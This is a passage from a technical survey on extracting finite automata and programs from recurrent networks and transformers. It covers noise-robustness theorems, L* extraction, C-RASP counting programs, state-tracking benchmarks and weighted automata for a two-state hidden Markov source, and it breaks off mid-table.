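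The two-state automaton describes the ideal network exactly, but it can be wrong about the program that runs the network after only a few dozen steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number to 1/3 is k/2²⁵ for some odd k, so 25 doublings turn it into exactly 0, where it stays.

### Who draws the boundaries

Kolen also argues that the complexity of an extracted language can come from the observer. He imagines a point moving around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Over all possible speeds, these pairs of runs form a language like aⁿbⁿ, which is *context-free*, meaning that a pushdown automaton can recognise it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions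 instead of two, the point moves as before, but the pairs become triples like aⁿbⁿcⁿ. That language is not context-free but *context-sensitive*, which is a higher class.

The example's higher complexity comes from combining the sentences of infinitely many points that move at different speeds. At one fixed speed and sampling rate, there are at most three different pairs of runs with two regions, and seven triples with three. These languages are finite, so a DFA can recognise them.

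The objection is stronger against imposing regions on a network's state vectors than against only giving the network strings and reading its answers. A classifier's input symbols and accept-or-reject decision are part of the network, so its language is fixed before anyone looks inside. L* learns from these decisions, and Blair and Pollack start from the network's own decision line. Researchers still have some freedom when they turn a next-symbol predictor into a classifier. Weiss and colleagues did this for aⁿbⁿ by rejecting strings with improbable symbols, and a different cut-off could have produced a different language.

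Clusters of state vectors are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) fed strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar, to random, untrained networks with two state units. The state vectors clustered by the last two symbols. The networks' random maps shrink the state space, so a vector's position depends mostly on recent symbols. The last two symbols also determine the state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters resembled grammar states without any training. Network 5 is the reverse case, an apparently exact automaton without obvious clusters.

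Kolen concedes that none of this may matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. That exception doesn't apply to someone who keeps the network and wants to verify it.

### What noise rules out

All of these problems involve distinctions that can become arbitrarily fine, and noise makes such distinctions unreliable. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, examined networks that carry out a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that their output is always correct even when noise moves the state vector by up to a fixed distance ε. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises his result as requiring the network's state space to contain a separate closed region for each state of the DFA. Each region must have an interior, so it cannot be a single point or a thin curve. Blair and Pollack add that Casey showed that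 grid-based extraction finds the automaton for these networks if the grid is fine enough.

Casey also claimed as a corollary that a network that withstands such noise can perform only finite-state computations. The proof assumed that a bounded, closed space can hold only finitely many separate regions with interiors. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that this assumption is false. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, for example those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, acknowledged that the proof was technically incorrect and gave a new one.

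The conclusion is easy to see if the noise can move the state to any point within ε of the intended one in each coordinate. Suppose the network has d state units whose values stay between −1 and 1. After any prefix, the possible state vectors then fill at least a cube with sides of length ε. If two prefixes in different Nerode classes could lead to the same vector, the network would treat them alike from then on and sometimes be wrong. Cubes for different classes therefore cannot overlap, so at most (2/ε)ᵈ of them fit in the state space. With two units and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 40,000 classes. The shrinking intervals are no longer a counterexample, because the noise gives every region a minimum size.

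Maass and Orponen proved a more general theorem that also allows for errors in the output. It has three conditions:

- The state vectors lie in a bounded set.
- After each step, random noise moves the vector, and the probability of each new position has a density. The set can be divided into finitely many pieces on which this density is uniformly continuous, with the same bounds whatever vector the noise acts on.
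- There is a fixed ρ above zero that works for strings of every length. The network may keep computing after the input ends. For a string in the language, the probability of being in an accepting state must reach at least 1/2 + ρ at some point after the input, and for any other string it must never exceed 1/2 − ρ.

Under these conditions the language is regular, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the network has unlimited computing time. The noise can be arbitrarily small, although less noise allows more states.

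The theorem says only that if a noisy version of a network recognises a language with a fixed margin, that language is regular. Networks 2, 3 and 7 ran without such noise, so the theorem does not show that they are finite-state. With noise, they might not recognise any language with a fixed margin, since strings that end close to the decision line would have nearly even chances of acceptance. The theorem also does not cover an LSTM's memory cell, whose values have no upper limit in theory. A counter that rounded itself to the nearest whole number at every step could remove any noise below 1/2 and count forever. An LSTM does not round in this way, so noise would add to the drift of its counter.

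Noise can also stop networks from recognising some regular languages. Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, some recurrent network recognises it without error as long as the noise stays below a sufficiently small bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded. Maass and Sontag prove in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks cannot recognise many regular languages if the noise is nonzero on a sufficiently large part of the state space. One example is the set of strings that begin with 0, although a DFA needs only three states to recognise it. If noise flips the network's record of the first symbol with probability 1/1,000 at each step, the record is right only about 57% of the time after 1,000 steps. This figure keeps falling towards 50% as strings get longer, so no fixed margin ρ above 50% works for all lengths.

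### How stable extracted automata are

Training with noise can push a network towards stable states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained simple networks of 20 tanh units on the seven Tomita languages and two others. Before applying tanh, they added Gaussian noise in proportion to each unit's previous value. Tanh is steepest near zero and almost flat near its extremes, so the noise has little effect on a unit's output when that output is close to −1 or 1. The noise and a penalty on large weights together left only a few active units, all nearly binary.

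On Tomita's third language, the network's four active units produced vectors in eight tight clusters, and each symbol moved all the vectors in a cluster to the same other cluster. Merging equivalent clusters gave the correct five-state DFA, and the method also recovered the smallest automaton for every other task. The vectors returned to the expected clusters within a few steps after Oliva and Lago-Fernández pushed them away.

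The networks' training strings had at most 100 symbols, but in tests on two of the languages, 20 networks per language made no errors on 100 strings of a million symbols each. A standard LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a. The second language requires a network to remember a string's first symbol, as in Maass and Sontag's example. The networks' accuracy over a million symbols is consistent with their theorem, because strongly saturated units can make a flip extremely rare without making it impossible.

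These results favour training with noise when the intended language is regular. They do not help with a language like aⁿbⁿ, because Maass and Orponen proved that a tanh network cannot recognise it reliably at every length under such noise.

Extraction methods can also force a deterministic result by limiting the data. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* describes CrySSMEx, a program that splits regions whose next state or output is ambiguous and merges those that behave alike. Like Blair and Pollack's procedure, it stops when the automaton is deterministic, but it checks only transitions in a finite set of recorded runs. Jacobsson and colleagues report that it has produced finite machines from chaotic systems and from networks trained on aⁿbⁿ. A finite record always fits some finite automaton, so the program can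 stop even if the network isn't regular.

The choice of extraction method matters most for imperfectly trained networks. Omlin and Giles (1996) noted that their clustering algorithm can extract different automata. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 networks of four designs on the Tomita languages and four bracket languages, with ten random starts. L* and methods that cluster the state vectors performed similarly on perfectly trained Tomita networks. When training was stopped early, at accuracies of no more than 90%, L* produced automata with more than 100 states for Tomita's fifth and sixth languages, while clustering produced automata close to the intended size.

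Dave and colleagues count this as an advantage of clustering, which it is for recovering the intended language but less clearly for verifying the network. A network that misclassifies at least a tenth of its test strings does not implement the intended DFA, and the extra states that L* finds may reflect the network's actual errors. With the clustering methods, they also extracted five automata from each network and kept the one that did best on a validation set. This favors automata that agree with the intended language even where the network does not.

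On the bracket languages, which no DFA can recognize perfectly, the accuracy of L*'s automata often varied by 16 to 22 percentage points between random starts for two of the network designs. With clustering, it varied by 5 to 15 points. Some automata that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did no better than guessing. The most stable results came from the O2RNN, a *second-order* network, which multiplies the input and the previous state together. Blair and Pollack's networks do this too, by using a separate map for each symbol. The accuracy of automata extracted from the O2RNN varied by only 0.5 to 3 points with either method. The MIRNN, which only approximates this multiplication, was one of the two designs for which L*'s accuracy often varied by 16 to 22 points.

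## Transformers that count by averaging

The recurrent networks in the earlier sections counted by adding to a number in memory. A transformer has no such number. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average over the symbols so far, which gives each symbol's share rather than its count. All the shares at one position have the same divisor, so comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing the two counts.

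### Balanced brackets in two layers

In transformers that generate text, *masking* sets the scores of positions after the current one to −∞, so an attention head gives them no weight (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). If the head scores all the other positions equally, then at position i it gives each of the first i positions a weight of 1/i. If the head's value is +1 for "(" and −1 for ")", its output is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by i.

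For "(()", the outputs at the three positions are 1, 1 and 1/3. The last output is positive, so a bracket is still open. For "(())", the fourth output is 0, so the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A later layer only has to test the sign, which does not depend on the divisor.

The last output is not enough, because "())(" also ends at 0 although its third symbol closes a bracket that nobody opened. The output at that position is −1/3. The feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, can mark every position that has a negative output with a 1 and all others with a 0. A second attention layer then averages the marks:

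| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| First layer, average of +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Mark for a negative average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, average of the marks | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The network accepts if both averages are 0 at the last position. Here the second one is 1/4, so it rejects.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, prove that this kind of counting works in a standard transformer for strings of any length. Their construction needs no information about positions. It puts a start marker before the string, which makes the divisor i + 1, and stores each average x as the pair −x and x. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each position's vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but these pairs already have a mean of 0, so it only rescales them. The rescaling can help, because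 it turns a vector that consists of a single pair (−x, x) into (−1, 1) for every positive x, however small. In fixed-precision arithmetic, however, a small enough x rounds to zero before this step, a limit that a later section covers.

A transformer recomputes each count from the whole prefix, so it has no forget gate that could gradually shrink the count. But the values for opening and closing brackets still have to cancel exactly. With the 0.99 and −0.98 of the earlier LSTM example, the average after n opening and n closing brackets is 0.005 instead of 0, and the error in the total grows with n, as it did there.

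### C-RASP

Yang and Chiang also define a small programming language for such computations, C-RASP. It is a restricted variant of RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a C-RASP program defines a truth value or a whole number at every position i of the string. A program can test which symbol is at a position, combine truth values with "and" and "not", and add, subtract and compare numbers. It can also count the positions up to i at which an earlier line is true. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

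Their program for Dyck-1 has seven lines, which can be shortened to five:

```
opens(i)      = number of "(" up to i
closes(i)     = number of ")" up to i
violation(i)  = opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) = number of positions up to i with a violation
accept(i)     = violations(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

Averaging heads count, and the feed-forward parts compare the counts. The C-RASP program for aⁿbⁿcⁿ checks that the number of b's with no c before them equals the total number of b's. It makes the same check for a's with no b or c before them. Together, these checks ensure that the a's come first, then the b's, then the c's. The program then checks that the three letters occur equally often. C-RASP programs can also recognize the majority language and the bounded bracket languages.

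C-RASP cannot recognize Dyck-2, for the same reason that the counter machines in the first section cannot. A machine can run a C-RASP program from left to right by keeping one running total per count, so the number of configurations again grows only polynomially with n.

The language also cannot express some regular languages. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) name two in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, each of which a two-state DFA can recognise. One is parity, the strings with an even number of a's. The other is the flip-flop language, the strings whose last symbol other than e is b. The flip-flop language is difficult because a program has to find the most recent symbol other than e, and totals do not record which symbol came last.

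A short proof shows that C-RASP programs cannot compute parity. In a string of only a's, the test "this symbol is a" is true everywhere, so the number of a's up to position i is i and the number of other symbols is 0. A comparison such as i − 5 ≤ 3 stops changing once i is large enough. From then on, the number of positions where it holds either stays the same or rises by one at every step, so comparisons that use this number also stop changing. Because a program has finitely many lines, it gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of a's, but the correct answer alternates with each added a. Jiang and colleagues use an extended C-RASP that can also test whether a position number leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. This would be enough for strings of a's, but when other letters are mixed in, the position no longer determines the number of a's.

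C-RASP can thus count without limit, unlike a finite automaton, but it cannot count modulo 2, which a finite automaton can do. A regular language is *aperiodic* if no string, read repeatedly, makes the language's smallest DFA cycle through two or more states. The regular languages that C-RASP can express are all aperiodic, but they don't include every aperiodic language, according to work cited in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

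Two results, which Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, make C-RASP relevant to trained networks. First, C-RASP can express exactly what transformers can compute if all their numbers outside attention have fixed precision. Second, under an idealised training procedure, transformers that learn from short strings are guaranteed to be correct on longer ones for exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a conjecture that no other languages have this guarantee. These results still allow some transformers to compute parity. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, cite a proof that transformers with soft attention can express it, but also several experiments in which they failed to learn it.

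### What trained transformers compute

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal observed in 2020 that transformers can learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The perfect transformer scores on aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1 that Sarrof and colleagues compared with Mamba's also suggest that transformers can learn such languages, but these scores do not show how they do it.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small trained transformers into programs in a language called D-RASP, which has one operation for each part of a transformer and allows unequal attention weights. The translation is exact if a linear map can replace each layer normalisation. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Removing every part that had little effect on the output left three lines. The same process reduced the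 program for a one-layer network trained on this task from 56 lines to three.

One of their networks had learned brackets of one type with at most four open at once. It was trained to predict, at each position, which symbols may come next. The extracted program has four lines and a single averaging step with equal weights, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. It then applies three rules:

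- An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of start markers.
- A closing bracket may follow if opening brackets have the larger share.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of one bracket, and the program can use it to represent the number 4. The smallest DFA for this language has six states. The program compares the difference between two counts with a limit instead of listing those states. A network that counts by averaging can therefore still recognize a regular language. If this network followed the program exactly, L* could in principle recover the six-state DFA from it.

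For the depth limits 2 and 12, the networks gave the two kinds of bracket different attention weights, and the programs were more complicated versions of the same algorithm. A network can still count with unequal weights if a later step corrects for them. For example, if an opening bracket weighs twice as much as a closing one, the string is balanced when the opening brackets receive twice as much total attention as the closing ones.

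The program for depth 4 has no second layer that checks earlier prefixes for violations. After "())(" the shares of "(" and ")" are equal, so the program would allow the string to end. This is harmless in the training task because the program has already ruled out the second ")" as a possible next symbol. But the task does not determine what the network does after an error.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. Networks for 14 formal languages generalised to the longer strings, and nine of these yielded a short program. The networks for three other languages did not generalise or yield a program. This fits the view that networks generalise when they have learned a simple program, although five of the 14 are unexplained. At least one of the five, the language of brackets of depth 3, yielded no program because no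 linear map could replace the network's layer normalisation. The programs are also not exact, since Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network at every trained position on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols.

### Keeping track of variables

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests models on much longer inputs. In its benchmark, StateBench, the model reads a sequence of assignments to a few variables and has to give or choose their final values. At the easiest of four levels, variables never change after their first assignment. At the second, new values overwrite old ones. At the third, a variable can increase by a fixed amount modulo some number, and at the hardest, two variables can swap values. The three easier versions of each sequence are derived from the one with swaps, so all four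 have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same places.

With finitely many variables and values, a finite automaton can handle each level exactly. For three variables with ten possible values each, it needs at most 1,000 states. But the theory predicts that transformers will have trouble from the second level on, because C-RASP covers only part of the second level. Parity is a simple case of the third level.

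The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths but did not generalise perfectly on either. Those without position encodings got worse immediately beyond 256 assignments, while those with rotary encodings, a common way of representing positions, got worse at roughly ten times that length. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a matrix at each step, generalised perfectly on the first three levels. Its better variant generalised on swaps up to about ten times the training length.

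The failure on the easiest level is the most informative, because C-RASP can express that level, so transformers trained by the idealised procedure would be correct on it at every length. Real training evidently falls short of that, and membership in C-RASP is at best a guide to how a trained transformer behaves on strings hundreds of times longer than those it was trained on.

Large commercial models show a similar ordering. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels without special training. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 input tokens. These results concern modular counting and swapping, and the benchmark does not test whether the models can keep an unlimited count.

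### L* on a transformer

Adriaensen and Maene run L* on a transformer using the approximate equivalence queries of Weiss and colleagues, but replace the state vector with the transformer's activations just before the output layer. The output depends only on these activations, just as a recurrent classifier's output depends only on its last state vector.

The analogy is incomplete. If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same vector, its later outputs are the same for both whenever the same symbols follow. This need not hold in a transformer, because later positions attend to the whole prefix, not just the last vector. For example, the averaging head described above outputs 0 for both "()" and "(())", but after one more opening bracket it outputs 1/3 for the first and 1/5 for the second. Merging two strings into one region is therefore riskier in a transformer than in a recurrent network,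 even if their vectors are identical.

For each language, Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32. Each transformer had one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers, and had to name the state that the intended automaton is in after each prefix. Since there can be more than two answers, the extraction produces a *Moore machine*, a DFA in which each state has a label instead of being accepting or rejecting. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds. The table shows some results on test strings of length 100, averaged over the three transformers. The third column gives the average length, including a start marker, up to which the transformer made no mistakes, so its maximum is 101.

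| Language | Accuracy on the last 10 positions | Length without mistakes | Intended machine extracted | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1's | 1.000 | 101.0 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Starts with 1 | 0.650 | 59.3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Parity | 0.458 | 17.1 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

For both bracket languages, L* returned exactly the intended automaton from every network, each time within 0.3 seconds. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. They add that if a transformer generalises poorly, L* runs until the time limit and returns a large automaton.

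The parity networks only partly support this. Their accuracy at length 100 was no better than guessing, yet L* returned the perfect two-state parity machine for two of the three, in 0.24 seconds or less. On average, the extracted machines agreed with their networks on only 49.6% of the last ten positions. The search for counterexamples starts with short strings, on which these networks were mostly right, and the approximate teacher accepted the hypothesis before reaching the lengths at which the networks fail. So extracting the intended machine does not show that a transformer has learned the intended language. The third run timed out, which at least indicated a problem.

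The intended machine does not exactly describe the transformers in the depth 2 result either. They were right on the last ten positions but made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average. A transformer can recover from an error because it computes each position's answer from the whole prefix, whereas a recurrent network that enters a wrong state has to continue from that state.

The method was a better diagnostic when Adriaensen and Maene trained the transformers on valid strings only. On the language of strings that contain only 1's, the transformers then scored 0% at the end of the test strings, and the extracted machines agreed with them completely. These machines lacked the failure state, which no training string had reached. A common measure, *sequence accuracy*, hides this defect. It counts a string as rejected as soon as the network rules out one of its symbols, so later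 predictions don't affect the score. Even a machine that ignores surplus closing brackets, and so treats "())" as balanced, can get a perfect score if it flags the third symbol as invalid.

### Extracting from an imitator

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) regard transformers as having no state, so they first train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and final internal vector, and then run L* on that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton describes the recurrent network, not the transformer, and that the extra network is unnecessary.

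For each language, Zhang and colleagues report how often the transformer agrees with the intended language, and how often the imitator and the automaton each agree with the transformer.

| Language | Transformer and language | Imitator and transformer | Automaton and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's, no other letters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
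| Brackets, depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

If the transformer has learned the language well, the detour does little harm. The transformer succeeds on even-length strings of a's but not on parity, probably because position encodings indicate a string's length but not how often a given symbol appears in it.

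The parity figures are strange. L* extracted the automaton from the imitator, which agreed with the transformer only half the time, yet the automaton agreed with the transformer almost always. If all the rates refer to the same strings, the automaton agreed with the imitator on only about half of them. The transformer may have given nearly the same answer to every string, and L* may have stopped early with an automaton that did the same. The 99.6% agreement would then be a coincidence rather than a sign of successful extraction.

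The automata had around 30 states where the transformers had trouble learning. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise particular sequences instead of learning the simple pattern. Adriaensen and Maene's objection is strongest here, because the imitator for divisibility by 3 disagreed with the transformer on about a third of the strings. The extra states may therefore reflect the imitator's errors.

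Both studies trained only on regular languages, so they do not show how L* behaves on a transformer that counts brackets without a depth limit. If such a network counted correctly, L* would have to produce the same growing sequence of automata as it does for a recurrent network, since the sequence depends only on the answers to its queries.

### Programs instead of automata

A C-RASP program is a more natural extraction target than a DFA for a transformer that counts, because a five-line program can describe Dyck-1 at every depth. But C-RASP programs are harder to check than DFAs. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. This is true even for programs that, like the Dyck-1 program, count the positions where a comparison between other counts is true.

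In their proof, Yang and colleagues turn a system of equations in natural numbers into a program whose accepted strings encode the solutions, with the number of x's in the string as the value of x. A single comparison of counts can express x + y = z, while x · y = z is harder to express. The program accepts some string exactly if the equations have a solution, and a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich implies that no general algorithm can decide whether they do.

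The result also limits learning. By Moore's result on comparing DFAs, a learner given an upper limit N on the number of states in its target DFA needs only strings of up to 2N − 2 symbols to identify the target's language. No computable function gives such a length for C-RASP programs of a given size. So no algorithm can learn every C-RASP program exactly and determine when to stop, even if it is given a limit on the program's size.

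Many individual programs can still be checked. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. Each count becomes a variable that increases by one whenever its condition holds. Existing verification tools for Lustre can try to prove that a program accepts nothing, or that one program accepts only strings that another accepts. The researchers also search for programs that fit given examples. For each of their benchmarks, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total.

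These programs come from example strings, whereas Huang and colleagues start from a network's weights. They show that, with rounding and suitable constants, D-RASP programs that do not use positions define the same functions as C-RASP. Jiang and colleagues' tool could therefore in principle check such a program. But a proof about the program would not carry over to the network, whose output may differ from the program's on up to a tenth of the test strings.

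## A two-state random source that needs infinitely many predictive states

The counting networks in the earlier sections had no exact finite automaton because recognizing the language they had learned requires unlimited memory. A network that predicts probabilities can also lack an exact finite automaton, even if its training data come from a machine with only two states.

The machine is a *hidden Markov model*, which moves at random between a finite number of states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. This one has two states, A and B:

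- From A, it emits 1 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2.
- From B, it emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, each with probability 1/2.

Travers and Crutchfield (2011) call this two-state source the Simple Nonunifilar Source in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*. A model is *unifilar* if the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state, as in a DFA. This source is nonunifilar because emitting a 1 from state A can lead to either state.

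### One state for every run of 1's

Suppose the source starts in A and emits n 1's in a row. It has either stayed in A throughout or moved to B at one of the n steps. Each of these n + 1 paths has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the source is now in A with probability 1/(n + 1) and in B with probability n/(n + 1). Only B can emit a 0, and it does so half the time, so the next symbol is 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)).

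For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5. The values keep rising towards 1/2, so they never repeat. A 0 always returns the source to A and restarts the count.

A *predictive state* is a set of histories after which the probabilities of all possible futures are the same. It is the probabilistic counterpart of a Nerode class. This source has one predictive state for each number of 1's since the last 0. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), a unifilar model of a source needs at least as many states as the source has predictive states. An exact deterministic automaton for this source, with a fixed table of probabilities in each state, therefore needs infinitely many states.

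The source can emit exactly the strings that do not start with 0 and never contain two 0's in a row. A DFA with three states recognises this set, so the source needs infinitely many predictive states only because of its probabilities.

Most of the infinitely many states are also very rare, since a run of 1's reaches length n with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the entropy of the distribution over the predictive states as about 2.71 bits, about the same as for six or seven equally likely states. Only about three runs in a hundred million reach 30 1's, so training data provide almost no evidence about what a network should predict after that. A trained network may continue the sequence correctly, settle on a constant or do something else.

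### Merging histories within a tolerance

A finite model can approximate this source by merging states whose predictions are nearly equal. Let n be the number of 1's since the last 0. The probability that the next symbol is a 0 is 0.45 when n = 9 and lies between 0.45 and 0.5 for larger n. A single state that covers every n ≥ 9 and predicts a 0 with probability 1/2 is therefore off by at most 0.05. With separate states for n = 0 to 8, the model has ten states, and it is in the merged state only about 1.1% of the time.

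The errors are small for each symbol but accumulate over a string. The ten-state automaton gives a run of 100 ones a probability of 10/2¹⁰⁰, about a tenth of the correct value, 101/2¹⁰⁰.

Ten states are the minimum if any two histories that share a state must have predictions within 0.05 of each other. Suppose the histories with i and j 1's share a state, and i is smaller than j. Reading another j − i 1's takes them to j and 2j − i, which must also share a state. Repeating this puts infinitely many histories into the same state as i, and their predictions approach 1/2. So i must be at least 9. But if only the automaton's own predictions have to be within 0.05 of the correct ones, five states are enough. The last state predicts 0.45 for every n ≥ 4, where the correct values lie between 0.4 and 0.5.

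*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) presents a version of L* that uses such a tolerance, t. Each entry in its observation table is the probability of a continuation's last symbol, given everything before it. Two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most t. If the automaton's and the network's predictions differ by more than t after some string, that string is a counterexample, and the learner adds all its prefixes to the table.

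Equality within a tolerance is not *transitive*, so x can equal y and y can equal z even when x does not equal z. After two, three and four 1's, the source emits a 0 with probability 0.333, 0.375 and 0.4 respectively. With a tolerance of t = 0.05, 0.375 equals both 0.333 and 0.4, but 0.333 does not equal 0.4.

This forces the learner to make arbitrary choices. With t = 0.05, its first hypothesis for this source has three states, one each for no 1's, one 1, and two or more 1's. The counterexample is 1111, where the automaton predicts 0.333 instead of 0.4. The learner has to place 11, 111 and 1111, which can't all share a state, and the rules allow it to group 111 with either 1111 or 11. If it groups 111 with 1111, the automaton has four states. If it groups 111 with 11, it has to separate them again, because adding a 1 to 11 gives 111, which is in the group, while adding a 1 to 111 gives 1111,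 which is not. The automaton then has five states.

### Equivalence instead of tolerance

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) avoids the arbitrary choices by replacing the tolerance with an equivalence relation, which is always transitive. For example, one can divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two predictions as equal if each symbol's probabilities fall in the same interval. Two histories belong to the same class if their predictions remain equal after every continuation. This gives a unique partition, and the paper's version of L* finds the corresponding automaton whenever the number of classes is finite.

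With κ = 20, each interval is 0.05 wide, and the source needs eleven states. Histories with nine and ten 1's get separate states even though their predictions differ by less than 0.005. After nine 1's, the probability of another 1 is exactly 0.55, the lower edge of an interval, and after ten it falls into the interval below. Weiss and colleagues considered such intervals but rejected them because they might split predictions too aggressively at the edges.

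Another option is to compare only the most likely next symbol. For this source that symbol is always 1, so the automaton has a single state. It would get a perfect score on any test that checks only the most likely symbol.

A learner that merges histories only when their predictions are within a tolerance of each other can also keep adding states forever, even when a tiny automaton would meet the tolerance. In an example from Carrasco and colleagues, strings consist only of a's, and the probability of another a is 0.4 after certain lengths and 0.6 after all others. With a tolerance of 0.15, a one-state automaton that always predicts 0.5 is accurate enough, but 0.4 and 0.6 are too far apart to count as equal. If the gaps between the special lengths keep growing, infinitely many histories are pairwise distinguishable, because for any two of them some continuation leads to 0.4 after one and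 0.6 after the other. The learner therefore needs a separate state for each of these histories and never finishes.

### How the tolerance works on trained networks

Weiss and colleagues tested their algorithm on two-layer LSTMs, mostly with t = 0.1. It recovered the exact structure within 73 seconds for three networks trained on automata with 9, 5 and 4 states.

Ten other networks were trained on data from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition. For nine of them, the algorithm reached a limit before the teacher accepted a hypothesis, and seven of the automata had almost 5,000 states, the most the table allowed. For the tenth, the teacher accepted a single-state automaton, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. With half the tolerance and no cut-off for rare strings, the algorithm extracted a 152-state automaton from the same network, and the predictions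 differed 9.3% of the time.

On six of the ten datasets, simple tables that predict the next symbol from the last few disagreed with the networks less often than the extracted automata did, at 8% to 44% of the time compared with 30% to 65%. So the tolerance keeps the automaton small when the network has learned a small machine, but it didn't for most of the other networks.

### Two-by-two matrices

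The source itself needs only two states, so a model that can keep track of a mixture of states can reproduce it exactly. A *weighted automaton* does this. It starts with a row vector, multiplies it by one matrix for each symbol it reads, and finally multiplies the result by a column vector to get a number. For this source, the row vector is (1, 0), the column vector has two 1's, and the matrices contain the transition probabilities:

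```
        | 1/2  1/2 |            |  0    0 |
  M₁ =  |          |      M₀ =  |         |
        |  0   1/2 |            | 1/2   0 |
```

For the string 110, the row vector changes from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), then (1/4, 1/2) and finally (1/4, 0). The entries of the final vector add up to 1/4, the probability that the source starts with 110. After n 1's, the vector is (1/2ⁿ, n/2ⁿ). Dividing the probability of n 1's followed by a 0 by the probability of n 1's gives n/(2(n + 1)), as before. The vector takes infinitely many values, but the automaton contains only seven nonzero numbers: four in the matrices, one in the starting row vector and two in the column vector.

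### Finite rank with infinitely many rows

The *Hankel matrix* of a function f on strings shows when such a description exists. It has a row for every prefix u and a column for every continuation v, and the entry is f(uv). Here is a corner of the matrix for the source, where f(w) is the probability that the output starts with w:

| Prefix | ε | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
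| 11 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 111 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 5/16 |

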